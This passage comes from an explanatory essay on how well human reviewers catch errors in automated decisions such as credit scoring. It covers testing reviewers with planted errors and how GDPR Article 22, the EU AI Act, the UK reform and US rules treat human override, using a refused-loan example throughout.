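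Defenders of review can fairly say that most experiments are artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI in real workplaces. A professional whose patient may die has more reason to be careful than a volunteer paid a few dollars. But she also reviews thousands of cases, often when she is tired, and few experiments last long enough to measure how that workload and fatigue affect her reviews. Each organisation therefore has to test its own reviewers.

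### How to test reviewers

One way to test a human override is to plant known errors in the AI's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The planted errors should include the most harmful kinds and some that look plausible, because a reviewer who catches only obvious nonsense adds little protection. Software must keep any planted error that the reviewer approves from taking effect.

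About 100 planted errors are enough to measure d to within roughly 10 percentage points. Planting them too often would teach reviewers to expect errors and make d look higher than it is. If one case in 50 contains a planted error and five reviewers each handle 100 cases a day, the test takes ten working days. The most serious errors need their own sample. If reviewers catch all 30 planted overdoses, they could still be missing up to 10% of real ones, by the rule of three.

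**2. Measuring wrong overrides.** To measure w, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides, independent experts have to decide a sample of ordinary cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision. Planted errors can't be used for this. If the sample includes 1,000 correct outputs and w is 2%, the margin of error is about 1 percentage point.

**3. Breaking both figures down by group and by hour** can reveal differences that an overall average would hide. If the system's error rate is 5% and w is 2% all day, but d falls from 60% in the first hour to 30% in the last, review cuts the error rate to 3.9% in the first hour but raises it to 5.4% in the last. A comparison between groups needs about 100 planted errors per group, and can show whether reviewers correct errors against White applicants more often than the same errors against Black applicants.

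**4. Reviewers can judge first.** *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a later experiment by Green and Chen, compared several ways of showing people a risk score. The best was to have people record their own estimate before seeing the score, then revise it. For defendants, this closed 60% of the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the score, compared with 46% when people saw the score from the start. For loan applicants, the figures were 82% and 68%. This method also reduced by 74% the racial difference in how people departed from the score.

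The gain in accuracy was small in absolute terms, and participants still could not tell how accurate the score was. Explanations of the score did not significantly improve accuracy. Telling people the outcome after each case made them less accurate, apparently because they began to give extreme estimates. Judging a case before seeing the score takes longer, so it suits dismissals better than photo labels. It also records how well reviewers do unaided, which the organisation needs to know if it ever has to switch the system off.

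**5. Minimum review time.** An organisation can time experienced reviewers as they check cases carefully, and set workloads to match. If a proper check takes six minutes, a reviewer working eight hours without breaks can do at most 80. Software can keep the approve button inactive until that time has passed, but this does little if reviewers still have a quota of 200 cases a day, or answer emails while they wait.

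**6. Override log.** For every override, the log should contain the reviewer's first judgement, the system's output, the final decision, the reason for any change and, where possible, the eventual outcome. The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer in the first table overrides about 3% of outputs and catches half of the errors. Somebody who overrode 3% of outputs at random would catch only 3% of the errors. Rewarding reviewers for disagreeing more often could therefore raise w without catching more errors.

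**7. Repeat the test as people get used to the system.** Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools took account of changes in people's behaviour. They propose randomly assigning reviewers to use the tool throughout the trial, never use it, or start or stop using it at different times.

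Suppose reviewers who have never used the tool decide 80% of cases correctly. First-time users get 88% right, long-term users 83%, and long-term users who have just lost the tool 76%. Accuracy with the tool is 8 percentage points higher at first, then falls by 5 points as using it becomes a habit. Long-term users' accuracy without the tool has also fallen by 4 points, which matters when the system fails. A one-day trial would have shown only the 8-point gain.

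Switching the tool on and off at random from case to case takes fewer resources, but Wang and Baiocchi show that it can give misleading results, because what people learn from the tool affects how they judge the next case without it.

**8. An organisation should decide before the test what result would lead it to withdraw the system.** Otherwise, if it has already paid for the software, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result. A hospital might decide to withdraw a prescribing system if reviewers miss more than 5 of 100 planted overdoses. The right response also depends on how safe the system is without review.

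| | The system would be safe enough alone | The system would not be safe enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Review reduces harm** | Keep the review if the benefit justifies the cost | Use the system only with review, and keep testing the reviewers |
| **Review does not reduce harm** | Let the system act alone, and check a random sample | Withdraw the system until the system or the review improves |

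In the bottom right-hand case, adding a second reviewer may not help. Two reviewers who each miss half of the errors independently would together miss a quarter, but if both trust the same plausible output, they may still miss half. The organisation would have to repeat the test with both reviewers before putting the system back into use.

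## Where the law requires a person to be able to override

Most laws on human oversight require only that a person has some role. Depending on the law, that person may have to make the decision (prior approval), be able to intervene while the system runs (supervision), or reconsider the decision if somebody objects (review afterwards). Few laws require an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors.

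### One refused loan

Suppose Anna asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. A credit agency's software gives her a score of 580. The bank's software refuses everyone below 600, so it rejects her within seconds. Her score is low because the agency has added another woman's unpaid phone bill to her record.

If a person has to decide, a loan officer must examine the application before the refusal goes out. This helps Anna only if the officer sees more than the score, because a score of 580 doesn't show a mistaken phone bill.

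If the law only requires that a person be able to intervene, an employee might watch a dashboard of the day's refusals. She would notice if refusals doubled overnight and could stop the software, but she would probably miss Anna's refusal, which looks like hundreds of others.

If Anna has a right to a review, the refusal stands until she objects. But she can then show that the bill isn't hers, which the loan officer didn't know and the software's data didn't include.

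Suppose the bank refuses 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly. If officers read every file but catch only 10% of the errors, they correct 100, or one for every 100 files. Now suppose the bank instead reviews refusals afterwards, only on request, and 5% of the wrongly refused applicants and 2% of the others ask. Staff read 230 files. If they correct 60% of the errors among them, 30 people get their loans, or one for every eight files. Review afterwards corrects far more errors per file here because applicants bring new evidence, but 970 people remain wrongly refused, 950 of whom never asked for a review.

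### "Solely" automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is one such decision. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read this as requiring a person in the loop, so that no decision is made without one.

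Under guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data, so a signature alone doesn't satisfy the rule. The Amsterdam court applied much the same test to Uber's reviewers in Kraków.

Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often gives people a right to have a human review the decision afterwards, rather than requiring a human to make it.

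Anna's bank would probably rely on the contract exception. Lawyers disagree about whether an automated refusal can be "necessary" when an employee could have made the same decision. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested amending the GDPR so that the possibility of a human decision would not prevent a company from using the exception.

EU countries had to apply new consumer credit rules from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. The consumer does not first have to prove that the decision was solely automated.

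### When the score is the decision

In 2023, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered a case much like Anna's. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender couldn't have explained the score to the applicant, because it didn't know how the score was produced, and Article 22 wouldn't have required the agency to explain it. Such an agency needs its own exception, and it usually has no contract with the applicant.

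The court did not set a figure for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. A regulator could check a bank's records to see how often this happens. If the bank refuses 99% of applicants below its cut-off, the score is effectively the decision. If officers approve a third of them after reading their payslips, the bank has a good argument that its staff decide.

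In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation they can understand. That case concerned a refused mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. Providing a complicated formula is not enough, but a company might explain how much different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could reveal the phone bill to Anna.

### Which uses the AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain two routes by which a system can become high-risk. One covers products, and their safety components, that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. Much software that reads medical scans falls under it. Cars have their own approval rules, so the Act's oversight article does not apply to them directly.

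The other route is Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that ranks job applicants, evaluates workers or helps to decide whom to dismiss. It does not include a program that advises a board to close a plant, unless the program also selects the people who will lose their jobs. A photo app that labels holiday pictures is not on the list either, although one such app labelled Black people as gorillas.

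Software that scores people's creditworthiness is on the list, even if a credit agency runs it and a bank uses the result. But the European Commission would exclude software used solely for loans it considers non-essential, such as travel loans. So Anna might have less protection if she wanted the €10,000 for a holiday than if she wanted it for a new boiler.

A company that hasn't developed an AI system can also take on the duties of a provider, the organisation that develops one. These are heavier than the duties of a deployer, an organisation that only uses a system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up an agent to sift CVs may therefore have to assess the system's risks, document it and register it.

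### When a person's involvement counts

Under the European Commission's draft of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid these duties by adding a person who approves each result, because a person's presence does not change what the system is for. A credit-scoring system stays high-risk even if a reviewer has full power to overturn the score. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, understates the draft's strictness by reading it as rejecting only reviewers who cannot in fact overturn the output.

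A person's role can matter when a provider claims an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision. It can help to show that the software only

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by the school year applied for;
- improves work that a person has already finished;
- looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case; or
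- prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

According to the Commission, a proper review is "meaningful and comprehensive" and reconsiders both the evidence behind the original decision and the software's result. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or finances. Anna's score does this, so human review would not exempt it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

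The AI Act creates a different incentive from the GDPR. A bank that adds a real human decision escapes the GDPR's Article 22 restriction on automated decisions, but it still has to meet the AI Act's oversight duties.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

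- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

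Neither article requires a person to examine every case. A bank could let software refuse Anna and still comply if a trained employee could monitor the system and reverse its results. Baum and Laux therefore read Article 14 as requiring a person to supervise the system ("on the loop") rather than take part in each decision ("in the loop").

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation, but it may not help Anna much. It covers a decision "taken by the deployer", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. In the Commission's example of a shared credit score, the credit agency is the deployer but the bank refuses the loan, so the right, read literally, might apply to neither. A court could apply the right anyway by treating the score as the decision, as in *SCHUFA*, but none seems to have done so under Article 86 yet. An opinion article published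 by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may add little to the one people already have under the GDPR.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due in August 2026 and those for regulated products in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, the GDPR remains the main general protection in the EU for someone in Anna's position.

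### Two people for a face match

The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock.

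EU or national lawmakers can drop the requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these uses can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most. The wording does not limit the exception to emergencies, such as a search for a kidnapped child, though lawmakers may have had such cases in mind.

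According to the explanatory text quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the system's operator. To benefit from the second check, a deployer should hide the first person's answer from the second person. As with police searches, a second look at the faces does not replace independent evidence.

### Where an override is not enough

Some uses of AI are illegal even if a person can override the system. The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025 with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

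The law firm Freshfields attributes the ban's focus on work and education to the imbalance of power there. An employee can't easily refuse a camera her employer installs. The ban covers emotions such as anger, sadness and fear, but not physical states such as tiredness, so a system in a lorry may still check whether the driver is falling asleep. A call centre may not track anger in its employees' voices, but it may analyse its customers' voices with software that will count as high-risk.

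A ban makes more sense than an override for software that labels employees' emotions. A supervisor who reviews the label "angry" has no better way to check it than the software had, because neither can observe what the employee felt.

### The UK's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make most significant decisions by software alone. It must tell people about such decisions and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

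The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When a company judges whether a person was meaningfully involved, it has to consider how much the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the standard may change without a new Act.

The reform would change little for Anna. A British bank could let software refuse her but would have to offer her a review, much as an EU bank must if it relies on the contract exception. The reform matters more when none of the EU exceptions applies. For example, a retailer whose software bans a suspected fraudster from its website may have neither his consent nor a contract that makes the ban necessary. In Britain, the retailer could now ban him first and have a person review the case if he objected.

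### American states

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Under federal credit law, an American bank would have to give Anna the main reasons for its refusal, and she could dispute errors in her credit file. Neither right requires a person to make the decision.

California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed general rules. From January 2027, covered businesses must tell people when software replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and lending. They must generally let people opt out, though they can often instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This test is more useful than the word "meaningful", because an auditor can check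 each part. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial laws cover, so the rules might not help Anna.

Minnesota gives people a right to question the result of profiling, learn the reason for it and have the decision reconsidered if the data were wrong. That right would suit Anna's problem, but the law has wide exemptions for banks and their data. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that provided for appeal to a human reviewer where feasible, but its legislature has since delayed and revisited it.

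The strictest duties apply in particular fields. In California, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, so a health insurer cannot leave such a refusal to software. The EU's Platform Work Directive similarly requires a person to decide whether to suspend a worker.

| Law | Must a person decide before Anna is refused? | What can Anna ask for? | Position in December 2026 |
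|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Human intervention, a chance to contest the refusal, an explanation | In force |
| EU AI Act | No, but a person must be able to override the system | An explanation, though perhaps not from the bank | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| UK reform | No | Human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal | In force |
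| US federal credit law | No | The main reasons, and correction of her credit file | In force |

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. After talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America. No written statement included that agreement. China said in its account of the talks that AI should remain "always under human control", but this does not specify whether a person must approve each strike or only be able to stop it.

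### Protection or a rubber stamp?

Supporters argue that these duties give somebody the job and the power to correct a machine. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". The AI Act's oversight duties have not started, so there is no evidence from them yet. There is some support from the GDPR, which the Dutch courts used to reject Uber's symbolic reviews.

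A right to object also has little value if people can't tell what went wrong. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumers' organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions when the algorithm is obscure. Anna can correct the phone bill only if somebody tells her it lowered her score.

Critics doubt that regulators can tell whether oversight is real. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system, but a regulator can see only procedure, such as a training certificate or a name on a rota. He cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. He expects contracts to settle the matter for now, with providers promising to pay if their human safeguard fails.

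Bauer is right that training records prove little, but he underestimates what a regulator could learn from a test. If an organisation can plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch, a regulator can ask for the results or watch a new test.

| Duty | Evidence of procedure only | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | An officer's name on every refusal | The share of planted errors that officers catch before a refusal goes out |
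| A person can intervene | A training certificate and a stop button | The time from a planted fault to a safe stop, and the number of cases affected meanwhile |
| A person reviews afterwards | A complaints page | How many refused applicants ask, how many refusals staff reverse, and both figures by group |

For example, a regulator could have the bank feed faulty data into a copy of its system. If the bank normally refuses 250 people an hour and staff take three hours to notice the problem, a real fault could send out about 750 wrong letters before anyone stopped it. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on whether the bank can find those people and reconsider their applications.

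A fair test of Anna's case would include errors that officers can find in the documents they have. If they miss a bill with another woman's date of birth, they need more time or better training. If the bank shows them only the score, the process is at fault, and the regulator should hold the bank responsible.

Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank on a checklist for compliance with the Act, found that companies building on another firm's general-purpose model may struggle to get the technical details they need to prove compliance. The organisation using the finished system, such as a bank, may then struggle to oversee it. Detailed technical standards should eventually help, but most were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report. Even without them, a bank can count how many refusals its officers reverse and give those officers the full credit file.
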